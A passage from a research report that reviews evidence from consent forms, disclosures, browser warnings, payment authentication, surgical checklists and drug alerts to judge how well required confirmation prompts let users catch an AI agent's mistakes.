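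All the participants saw the terms, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 93 percent agreed and 98 percent missed the clauses about data sharing and the child. So requiring an answer doesn't make people read, at least when the text above the button is long. This is a serious concern for prompts that contain a lot of detail, such as a ten-step plan, but it is weaker evidence about a prompt with one sentence and a price.

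The NameDrop results are a real example of the problem with IMDA's override rate. About 7 percent of participants declined the terms, but only 2 percent noticed the outrageous clauses, so most of those who declined must have had some other reason. A regulator that counted refusals as evidence of attention would have overestimated the number of attentive people by a factor of at least three.

People who declined the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than people who accepted. Reading the terms may have put them off, or they may have read more carefully because they were already suspicious. Participants who felt more overloaded by information tended to read less, which is consistent with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's accumulation problem but doesn't prove that overload made them read less.

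### Consent to clinical trials

Clinical trials offer much better conditions for disclosure, because the decision can affect a person's health and a researcher is normally there to explain the form and answer questions. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested what people understood about a trial. Most of these people had agreed to take part, or were parents who had agreed for a child.

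| What people needed to understand | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Some participants might get a placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment (randomisation) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

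These results are far better than those for software licences, although they measure whether people understood a form rather than whether they opened it. They are still poor, given that these people had signed to say they understood. Nearly half didn't know that chance would decide their treatment, and their signatures didn't reveal this. A log of approved prompts likewise can't show whether users understood what they approved.

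The true figures may be lower, because someone who picks the right option from a list may have guessed. Studies that let people answer in their own words found less understanding of several items, including the purpose of the study, than studies that offered a choice of answers. Only 54.9 percent of people could name at least one risk, and people became less likely to name one as more time passed after they gave consent.

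The differences between items give some support to the prediction that people understand familiar matters better than technical ones. Everyone has some experience of leaving an activity they had agreed to join, but few people have met randomisation outside a trial. People with less education were less likely to understand either randomisation or placebos. The comparison is imperfect because different studies tested different items, and the harder items may have been explained less clearly.

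Understanding of these items didn't improve measurably over 30 years. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that trials may have become more complicated, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that understanding may already be as high as it can get. The last explanation seems unlikely, because they cite experiments in which better forms and longer discussions improved understanding. Their analysis may also have been too weak to detect an improvement. *The reality of informed consent*, a newer review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), also describes patients' understanding of the basic elements as limited.

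Critically ill patients were less likely than others to understand the nature of the study or its benefits, or to name a risk. An agent's user is rarely that ill, but may well be driving, working or half asleep when a prompt arrives. The average catch rate could hide large differences between the same person at a desk and on a train.

### Restaurant grades and the behaviour of firms

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known case of a disclosure that seemed to work. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their last inspection. Unlike a mortgage form or a privacy policy, a letter takes only a second to read. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue came to depend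 more on their hygiene.

Ho, who also studied New York's grades, later re-examined the Los Angeles result with two colleagues and better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck Southern California before grading began. Illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. Once they allowed for this, the 20 percent effect disappeared.

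The remaining evidence, the higher inspection scores, is weaker. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous when a single point could lose a restaurant its A. Ho's critique therefore leaves the case for grades much weaker than it looked, although it doesn't prove that grades had no effect. The same problem would arise if regulators judged a confirmation mandate by whether complaints fell after it started, since complaints might have fallen anyway.

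Counting readers also misses any effect that an unread disclosure has on firms. In the period that McDonald and Cranor describe, US companies mostly didn't have to publish a privacy policy, but the Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that broke its published policy. The Commission even pursued Cartmanager, a shopping-cart software provider with no policy of its own, for renting out customer lists even though the shops it worked for had promised not to sell customers' data. The customers had some protection whether or not they had read those promises.

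The mortgage rule has a stronger version of this effect. A lender generally can't raise the costs on its initial estimate by more than a small margin unless circumstances change, so the estimate limits the bill even for borrowers who never look at it. A confirmation prompt could do the same for the Lisbon traveller. If the prompt showed a fare of €280 and the law held the agent to it, the traveller couldn't be charged more even after tapping "approve" without reading, but would still get the wrong flight if the date was wrong.

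Disclosure can also make firms look more careful than they are. TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies, gave websites a seal to display. One study that McDonald and Cranor cite found that sites with the seal typically had less protective policies than sites without it. Similarly, a developer might advertise that its agent always asks before it pays, and put less effort into making sure it proposes the right payments.

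Reading rates are also weak evidence of how much people lose by not reading. Most clauses in a software licence never affect the buyer, so ignoring the licence is usually harmless and may be sensible. The same could be true of ignoring prompts from an agent that almost never makes a mistake.

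## Experiments with clearer disclosures, warnings and questions

Many of the disclosures that people ignored or misunderstood were long, technical or hidden behind a link, so a regulator might reasonably hope that better ones would work. Researchers have tested this by giving different versions of a message to similar groups of people. Some experiments only gave people the text, others made them click before continuing, and a few made them answer a question, which is harder to do without thinking.

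### Text that people only receive

Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, achieved one of the largest improvements. Working for the US Federal Trade Commission, they designed a mortgage form from scratch instead of starting from what the law required. The first of its three pages listed all the key costs in simple language, and they left out anything confusing or less important. They gave 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage the paperwork for two invented loans. Half got the new form and half the forms then in use. People with the new form answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 61 percent for people with the old forms.

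The share of people who couldn't identify the total up-front cost fell from 87 percent with the old forms to 22 percent with the new one. The improvement was larger for complicated loans than for simple ones. But with either form, 30 percent of people missed a large balloon payment (a lump sum due on top of the regular payments), even though the new form highlighted it.

The test shows what people can find in a form when someone asks them about it, but real borrowers aren't questioned this way. A better form doesn't help borrowers who don't look at it, and some of those Lacko and Pappalardo interviewed had relied on their loan officer or broker instead of checking the terms themselves.

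*Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019) reports a series of online tests commissioned by the British government. In one, which used a clothing shop's checkout page, people answered 42 percent of questions about the terms correctly when the terms were behind a link. A short summary written as questions and answers raised this to 58 percent, and one with icons to 57 percent. Putting the full terms in a scrolling box on the page raised it to 54 percent, so most of the benefit may have come from removing the link. A confirmation prompt already has that advantage, because the user sees the text without having to open anything.

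Two popular ideas didn't improve understanding in these tests: using shorter words and sentences, and adding more than 20 icons to a long privacy policy. Notes that appeared when customers typed in personal details helped a little, raising scores from 42 to 46 percent.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, found almost no benefit from better design. They ran a survey about risky sexual behaviour and varied the privacy notice that came before it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the six versions used recommended techniques, such as clear titles and concrete examples, to varying degrees. A control group saw a blank screen. The techniques had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be or how much they revealed. The policy allowed the researchers to sell the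 answers and give them to insurers, yet people who were shown it said they were satisfied with it, as did those who saw the blank screen.

Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices were useless. To avoid suspicion, he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before they collected the data.

Motivation probably explains much of the contrast with the British tests. The Behavioural Insights Team paid people a small reward for each correct answer, so they had a reason to read. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants had come to answer a survey, and the notice delayed them. A user waiting for an agent to book a trip is in much the same position.

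Clearer wording may not change what people believe, even when they read it carefully. The University of Chicago Law School describes another experiment, by Strahilevitz and Kugler, in which more than 1,400 Americans read either vague or explicit extracts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. Evidence suggested that they read closely, but both groups had the same beliefs about what they had agreed to. Strahilevitz thinks ordinary people rely more on their experience of what companies do than on the wording. Similarly, a traveller who expects the agent to get the date right might rely on that expectation more than on what a prompt says.

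In the text experiment that most resembles an agent's prompt, Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, asked 300 people to accept or reject the privacy policies of 36 imaginary apps. For each app, they named five "red flags", such as tracking the user's location. A policy with more than two of them counted as bad. Accepting a good policy could raise a participant's chance of winning $8, and accepting a bad one could lower it. Some policies used short, separate sentences and others used wordy legal paragraphs. Some also contained ten irrelevant items.

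Wordy text made people accept more bad policies, while irrelevant items made them reject more good ones. If the same is true of prompts, wordiness lowers the catch rate and unnecessary detail increases wrong refusals. Irrelevant items also reduced overall accuracy more than wordy text did, even though people spent longer on them. A developer who tries to be thorough by adding the airline's baggage rules and the hotel's star rating to every prompt could therefore make users' decisions worse.

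Bucher and colleagues found that people made better decisions when more money was at stake, but higher stakes reduced their acceptance of bad policies much less than their rejection of good ones. This weakens the assumption that users will pay attention when it matters. Other features of the experiment made bad policies easier to catch, since participants knew exactly what to look for and half of the policies were bad. Few people would use an agent if half of the actions it proposed were unwanted, so users would probably see bad proposals less often than the participants did.

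### Whether better text changes what people do with money

A user can understand a message and still ignore it, so trials that follow people's later behaviour are valuable. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) worked with a chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. For two weeks, staff at 77 stores handed over the cash in envelopes printed with different messages. Bertrand and Morse randomly assigned a message to each store for each day.

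One envelope compared the annual interest rate, 443 percent, with the rates on credit cards and other loans. Another showed the cost in dollars. Borrowing $300 for three months would cost $270 in fees from a payday lender, but $15 in interest on a credit card. A third showed how many times people typically renew a loan before they repay it.

The dollar message had the clearest effect. Over almost four months, people who got the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54 percent of pay periods, and the dollar message reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11 percent. The reduction was smaller in the first pay period than in the second, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to stop borrowing. The trial was too small to show that the dollar message worked better than the other two. A savings planner with a fridge magnet had no effect.

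This is an impressive result for one envelope, and the borrowers didn't have to answer anything. They received it after agreeing to the loan, so it influenced only later decisions. A receipt from an agent might have some of the same effect, for example by showing how much the agent had spent that month. However, *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), on the blog Credit Slips, points out that the trial doesn't account for how lenders might react. If every lender had to use such envelopes, some would presumably look for ways to weaken them.

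A larger trial in Mexico was less encouraging. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, sampled more than 160,000 of a bank's riskier credit card customers and sent some of them one of seven messages. Only 3 percent of the customers they surveyed claimed to know their exact interest rate, which averaged 44 percent a year. Yet telling people their rate had no effect on how much they owed, whether they paid late or whether they closed the account. A warning against overconfidence about repayment lowered customers' debt by only about 0.7 percent.

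Telling customers they were high-risk had a larger effect, reducing late payment by 8.2 percent, from roughly 11 percent of accounts to 10. But telling others they were low-risk increased late payment by 7.6 percent. The effects Seira and colleagues found lasted one or two months at most. The messages arrived in envelopes that looked like the monthly statement, so some customers may not have opened them.

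The low-risk message gives reason for caution about prompts that reassure users, such as ones showing the confidence score that IMDA suggests. If a high score makes users less careful, they could catch fewer of the agent's mistakes that have high scores.

### Warnings that people must click past

Android phones used to list an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or text messages, before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this screen in 2011 for *Android Permissions*, using an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25. In both, only 17 percent of people paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42 percent didn't know that permissions existed, although the screen appeared before every installation from the official store.

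Only 3 percent of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. But a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a real occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Having to stop gave this minority a chance to act on what they read.

Permissions are technical and few users can judge them, so the 17 percent figure is a poor predictor of how users will respond to payment prompts, though it may be fairly accurate for prompts about data access.

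Browser warnings provide better evidence about design. When Chrome can't confirm that an encrypted connection to a website is secure, it stops and shows a warning that lets the user turn back or continue. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote this warning in simple, brief language and gave it a new layout, with a bright blue button to turn back and a grey link to continue that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In 2014 they tested each version on more than 4,000 real warnings.

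| Wording | Layout | Share of warnings after which users turned back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone made almost no difference, but the layout nearly doubled the share of users who turned back. After Google released the grey version to everyone, that share rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent several months later. Each figure comes from more than 20 million warnings.

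The new text hardly improved understanding. In a separate survey, people chose between two explanations of the danger, and 49 percent of those who saw the new text chose correctly, no better than guessing, compared with 38 percent of those who saw the old text. Felt and colleagues had wanted to inform users but settled for influencing what they did. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings and found that both understanding and compliance still needed improvement.

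A steering layout is harder to justify for an agent. Google couldn't tell which of its warnings were about real attacks and which came from badly configured websites, so the 58 percent mixes correct refusals with wrong ones. Suppose a new layout raises the catch rate and the rate of wrong refusals by the same amount. By the earlier formula for the value of a prompt, this is worthwhile only if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *M*

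If 2 percent of actions are unwanted (*p*) and each wrong refusal costs €5 (*M*), steering users towards "refuse" is worthwhile only if a correct refusal avoids a loss (*L*) of more than €245. That could be true of a permanent deletion or a large payment, but steering users this way before a €10 purchase would mostly block purchases they wanted.

Extra steps have a similar trade-off. Firefox users had to click four times to get past a warning, and such hurdles raised compliance by 2 to 15 percent in the studies that Felt and colleagues cite. But in one laboratory experiment, some people found the Firefox warning so complicated that they asked to use another browser.

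### What repetition does

Most Chrome users saw this warning once a month or less, which gave them little chance to get used to it. An agent could ask for confirmation once a minute. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied repetition directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They explain habituation as an automatic comparison in the brain. After someone first sees a warning, the brain keeps a model of it, and the person gives less attention to later warnings that match the model.

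In the first experiment, people looked at warnings on five consecutive working days while a scanner measured their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention fell as the warnings were repeated, and only partly recovered overnight. It fell considerably less for warnings that changed their appearance each time, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

The second experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about risky permissions. They heeded the ordinary warnings much less as the weeks passed, while warnings whose appearance changed lost their effect more slowly and still worked well at the end. Three weeks is long enough to rule out a brief novelty effect, but someone who uses an agent for a year might get used to the changing warnings too.

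Earlier experiments repeated messages within a single session. Vance and colleagues summarise one by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. This supports the prediction that extra prompts make each prompt less effective, at least when they look alike.

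Vance and colleagues criticise such experiments for showing people unrealistically many warnings. The objection is fair for browsers, but a coding agent that asks before every command may come closer to that number. Researchers have since tested long sessions with agents themselves, and those tests are better evidence of how quickly the catch rate falls.

Changing a prompt's appearance draws attention to it but doesn't show whether the action is wrong, and a jiggle before each of 20 harmless payments in a day may just be irritating. Moving the buttons interrupts reflexive taps more directly, because the user can't tap the same spot every time. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, whom Vance and colleagues cite, found that people in risky situations ignored a warning less often when its buttons changed places at random.

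### Questions that need an answer

A prompt could require an answer that users can't easily give without reading it, instead of a tap. In medicine, the best-known version is teach-back, in which a doctor asks patients to explain in their own words what they have agreed to, corrects any mistakes and asks again. The doctor would then find out if a patient had signed the form without realising that their treatment would be chosen at random.

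Teach-back may help for several reasons. Patients have to recall the information, the doctor learns what they have misunderstood and explains it again, and they get more of the doctor's time. Longer discussions have improved understanding in other experiments, so part of any gain from teach-back could come from the conversation rather than from answering the question. A phone prompt can reproduce the question far more easily than the conversation with a doctor.

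More engaging consent materials don't necessarily lead to different decisions. At a workshop recorded in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), Tamar Krishnamurti of Carnegie Mellon University presented a test of consent materials designed around patients' needs. People engaged with them much more, but the factors critical to their decision didn't differ. Krishnamurti listed as an open question whether the online participants were reliable.

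Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, as reported by Felt and colleagues, found that people made better decisions about which programs to install when the messages they saw beforehand included small hurdles. This is some evidence that a little effort improves choices, and it is more relevant to agents than a rise in refusals, because going ahead can also be a good decision. One possible reason is that a hurdle such as typing the name of the program's publisher directs people's attention to the important words, while a plain delay only makes them wait.

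The Behavioural Insights Team found little or no evidence that it helps to let customers make choices about a policy while they read it. Customers can choose a setting because it sounds appealing, without learning anything about the rest of the policy.

Some of the strongest evidence for questions comes from the methods of the text experiments, which show that researchers who need people to understand something don't rely on an "I have read this" button. Lacko and Pappalardo's participants studied the forms because they had to answer questions about them. Bucher and colleagues went further and let people start only after they had correctly worked out the payoffs in 12 scenarios. Anyone who made a mistake learned which answers were wrong and could try again, though those who did too badly had to leave. Of the people who passed, 83 percent had answered everything correctly at the first attempt.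 Nobody compared this with a version that had no test, so the experiment doesn't show how much people learned from the questions.

It also matters what the question asks. If the Lisbon agent has chosen the wrong flight and asks the traveller to type the departure date shown on the screen, even a careful traveller can copy "13" without noticing the mistake. Asking which day they need to arrive would check the booking against what they wanted. Teach-back has the same weakness when patients can repeat the doctor's words without understanding them, so doctors ask patients to explain in their own words.

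### Which features helped more than once

Putting a few relevant facts directly in front of people has worked most consistently. It worked for American mortgages and for the British clothing shop. In a Danish test described by the Behavioural Insights Team, a summary with icons raised the average score on five questions from 3.4 to 4.7. Bucher and colleagues add that leaving out irrelevant facts improves decisions as well as understanding. The clearest exception is Ben-Shahar and Chilton's survey, where people had little reason to care about the notice.

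A layout that favours the safe choice has also worked more than once. Besides the Chrome redesign, Felt and colleagues briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, and the share who turned back rose to 44 percent. Changing how a warning looks has slowed habituation in single sessions, over five days and over three weeks. However, the same group of researchers ran much of this work, so replication by others would be valuable.

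The evidence here for printing dollar costs on payday loan envelopes and for the high-risk message in Mexico comes from one trial each. Simpler wording alone did not improve understanding in the British tests and barely changed behaviour in Chrome.

None of these settings closely matches an agent's confirmation prompt. Mortgage forms concern one large decision that people expect to make, whereas a prompt interrupts them with a small one. Browser warnings also interrupt people, but they are rare and concern a technical danger that few users can judge. The three-week phone experiment is closer, because people saw the warnings repeatedly while trying to do something else. Bucher and colleagues' experiment is closest in another respect, because every request had a right answer and they could count both kinds of mistake. A good test of confirmation steps would combine the two by hiding known errors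 among ordinary requests over several weeks of normal use.

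## Before-and-after studies of confirmation steps required in payments, hospitals and online sales

Authorities and hospitals have sometimes required people to confirm before a payment, an operation, a prescription or an online purchase. These requirements are the closest precedents for making AI agents ask for confirmation, because they involve real decisions over months or years, and in most cases somebody measured the results. But few of the studies have a good comparison group, so it is often hard to tell how much of a change the confirmation step caused.

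### Approving payments in the EU

Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The bank or other payment provider must check the payer's identity using at least two independent factors from three categories, which the law firm Freshfields (2026) lists as knowledge, possession and inherence. A shopper might enter a password (knowledge) and approve the payment on their own phone (possession) with a fingerprint (inherence).

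For remote payments, such as those on a website, the law also requires dynamic linking, which means the customer's approval produces a code that works only for one amount and one payee. The customer must know the amount and the payee when approving, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. The resulting message is short and contains two relevant facts, which is roughly what worked best in the experiments on disclosure.

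The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, compares payments with and without this authentication check. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. For card payments within the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without the check as with it. When the payee's provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, the fraud rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

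The EBA and ECB conclude that the rule has reduced fraud. They are probably right about cards, but complete data begin only in 2022, so they compare payments that providers authenticated with payments that they didn't, rather than fraud before and after the rule. Providers can skip the check when a payment looks safe, which should lower the fraud rate among unauthenticated payments. But the EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters target payments likely to escape the check, so authentication may move some fraud elsewhere rather than prevent it.

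Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among authenticated transfers than among the rest. The EBA and ECB attribute this to providers mostly authenticating larger and riskier transfers and skipping safe ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. This explanation is plausible, but if selection can reverse the result for transfers, it could also distort the favourable result for cards.

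A bigger problem with treating these figures as support for confirmation prompts is that authentication can stop a lot of theft without making customers more attentive. A thief with a stolen card number usually doesn't have the victim's phone, so the payment fails even if nobody reads the prompt.

It does much less against fraudsters who persuade customers to pay them, for example by posing as the bank. Such manipulation accounted for 65 percent of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 and 74 percent in 2024, while the total rose by 24 percent to €2.5 billion. Losses from manipulation therefore grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. Customers bore about 85 percent of transfer losses in 2024, mainly because of such scams, according to the EBA (2025).

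An agent's mistake is more like one of these scams than a theft, because the right person is holding the phone and can approve the wrong payment. Dynamic linking would still give the Lisbon traveller some protection. If the traveller approved €280 for the airline, the agent couldn't use that approval to pay €380 or to pay another company. But the code would still work if the agent booked a flight on the wrong day at the same price.

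### Payments that nobody has to approve

Customers don't have to authenticate every payment. In 2024, 60 percent of card transactions went through without authentication, many of them contactless payments in shops. Several exemptions resemble ways to reduce how often an AI agent asks for confirmation. A customer can put a payee on a trusted list, which is a standing rule. A provider can skip the check after analysing a payment's risk, which is a form of automated review.

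The EBA and ECB report the following fraud rates for remote card payments without authentication in the second half of 2024:

| Reason for not authenticating | Fraud as a share of value |
| --- | --- |
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.02% |
| Provider's risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Payment started by the merchant | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |

Most of these rates are well above the 0.033 percent for all card payments in 2024, which includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare. The rate for all remote card payments, 0.091 percent, is a fairer benchmark. Fraud was far below that rate for trusted lists, slightly below it for risk analysis, and above it for recurring payments.

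The result for trusted lists may not be reliable. In the second half of 2022 the same rate was 0.19 percent, and trusted-list bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than bank transfers in general. So the evidence on standing rules is mixed, and it concerns fraud rather than an agent's mistakes.

Only providers with low fraud rates can use the exemption for risk analysis, and only for remote payments of up to €500. This combines a confirmation mandate with a performance standard, since providers must keep fraud low to ask for confirmation less often. A regulator could give agent developers a similar incentive by letting them drop some prompts while their rate of unwanted payments stayed low.

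Exemptions also give firms a chance to avoid the rule. Payment providers reported 26 percent of the remote card payments they didn't authenticate in 2024 as outside the rule's scope. The EBA and ECB consider this share high and want further investigation into whether providers applied the law correctly.

The main cost of authentication is lost sales, when customers abandon a purchase because they can't find their phone, the check fails or they lose patience. Fraud statistics count completed payments, so they leave out these losses. As a rough calculation, if the check halves fraud on remote purchases from 0.09 to 0.045 percent of their value, it saves 4.5 cents per €100. A shop that makes €10 of profit on each €100 sale would then lose more than it saves if the check drove away more than 0.45 percent of genuine purchases, or about one in 220.

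This leaves out some benefits, such as the distress victims avoid and the fraud criminals no longer attempt. It also treats every abandoned sale as a loss, although some shoppers buy the same thing elsewhere. Even so, it helps explain why the EU allowed so many exemptions.

### Payments started by an AI agent

The current EU and UK payment rules predate AI agents that can shop, but they still apply to agents' payments. The law firm Ashurst reads the rules as requiring strong customer authentication when an agent starts a payment on a payer's behalf or sets up a mandate for a merchant to take later payments.

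Pinsent Masons, another law firm, describes two ways to ask customers less often. A customer could authenticate once, when signing up for a service, to authorise the agent's later actions, or could put preferred shops on a trusted list. The sign-up approach seems hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because a customer who signs up in March can't know the amount and payee of a purchase in June. Solicitors Journal raises the more basic question of whether the check should establish the consumer's identity or the authority the consumer gave the agent.

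The EU is about to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A committee of the European Parliament approved the new rules on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) dates the final vote to 14 December.

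The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) requires providers to authenticate a payer who orders an electronic payment, with dynamic linking if the order is remote. Providers needn't authenticate the payer when the payee starts the payment "without any interaction or involvement of the payer", as when a streaming service collects its monthly fee.

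Matt Berryman, who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that firms can't treat an agent's purchases as payments of this second kind. (MIT stands for merchant-initiated transaction.) A customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. The exception also requires the customer to have given a mandate to the merchant, but people who use agents typically give it to the agent. A standing mandate to the merchant would still qualify, but the customer would have to authenticate when setting it up remotely through the payment provider. This is one practitioner's reading, not a court's, though it fits the text closely.

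If Berryman is right, the EU will soon have something close to a requirement that users confirm agents' remote payments, though nobody designed it for agents. The Lisbon traveller would have to approve the flight and the hotel unless an exemption applied. A €280 ticket could qualify for the exemption based on risk analysis, and the traveller might then see no prompt. Payment law does not cover the email or the deleted calendar entry.

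Two other parts of the Council's text could matter for agents. Customers would have to authenticate to raise a spending limit remotely, so an agent couldn't raise the limit on its own. Providers would also have to monitor transactions for fraud before executing them, so the EU would require automated review as well as confirmation.

The UK kept strong customer authentication after leaving the EU, but the government plans to take the requirements out of technical standards, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could then put parts of them into its own rules and guidance, for "more agile and outcome-based regulation". In its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, the government concedes that the existing regulations may not fully accommodate AI agents and asks whether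 the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating.

In October 2026 the FCA was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and what consents are in place, and should consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. This leaves open whether the customer must approve each payment, so for now British firms have to apply existing rules to payments made by agents.

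Nobody yet has good data on how well authentication works when an agent pays. *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes agents that start payments within a mandate without a person authorising each one. It notes that agents have only a small share of the market so far.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers a much better test of whether a required pause makes people notice mistakes, because the people who answer are the ones who could have made the mistakes. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist requires the surgical team to stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

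Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

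These improvements were large, and health authorities around the world soon promoted the checklist. From 2010, Ontario hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

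Chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but a fall in deaths of almost half is outside that range.

One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but this was self-reported. Lucian Leape, a prominent patient safety researcher, wrote in an editorial published with the study that box-ticking was the most likely reason. He also argued that teams need time and support to change how they work, and three months may have been too short.

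Another explanation is that Ontario had less to gain. Its death rate was already below the rate the first eight hospitals achieved with the checklist, partly because its figures included many low-risk procedures. In the first study, the death rate fell by more than half at hospitals in poorer countries. At those in richer countries it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a change that was not statistically significant.

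The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement at the same time would have counted in the checklist's favour. The hospitals had volunteered, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. The Ontario study relied on routine records, which can miss complications that a dedicated researcher would find.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent of operations. The random order makes it unlikely that some other improvement coincided with the checklist each time, so the checklist is harder to dismiss entirely. It seems most likely that the checklist works when teams use it properly and that a mandate can't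 guarantee that they will.

A surgical team has some advantages over a person with a phone. Several people hear each question, and one of them can object if the surgeon answers carelessly. Many checklist items also let the team fix a problem and continue. If nobody has given the antibiotics, someone can give them and the operation goes ahead. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent. A prompt would share a little of this advantage if it let the Lisbon traveller correct the date as well as refuse the ticket.

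### Drug-order alerts

Hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions is closer to an agent's prompts. The alerts interrupt one busy person, often many times a day, and most of them can be dismissed with a click. Doctors "override" an alert when they go ahead with the order anyway. (This is the reverse of IMDA's usage, in which a person overrides an agent by rejecting its action.)

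Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the existing studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. A high rate could mean either approval fatigue or software that raises too many false alarms. Nanji and colleagues tried to tell these apart in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode about 53 percent of more than 157,000 alerts, and the researchers judged about 53 percent of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

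If that sample was representative, doctors went ahead when they shouldn't have after roughly a quarter of all alerts, and were right to ignore the software after slightly more. As with IMDA's measure, the override rate alone couldn't have shown this.

Two randomised trials tested whether a more demanding alert would make doctors more likely to drop risky orders involving warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with certain other drugs. In one, Strom and colleagues (2010) compared an ordinary alert that doctors could ignore with a customised one that required a response. The customised alert did no better, with doctors dropping the risky order after 25 percent of customised alerts and 28 percent of ordinary ones.

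Few studies have directly tested whether requiring people to answer an alert makes a difference. This one supports the prediction that it makes little difference, but it is a single trial, and the two alerts also differed in content.

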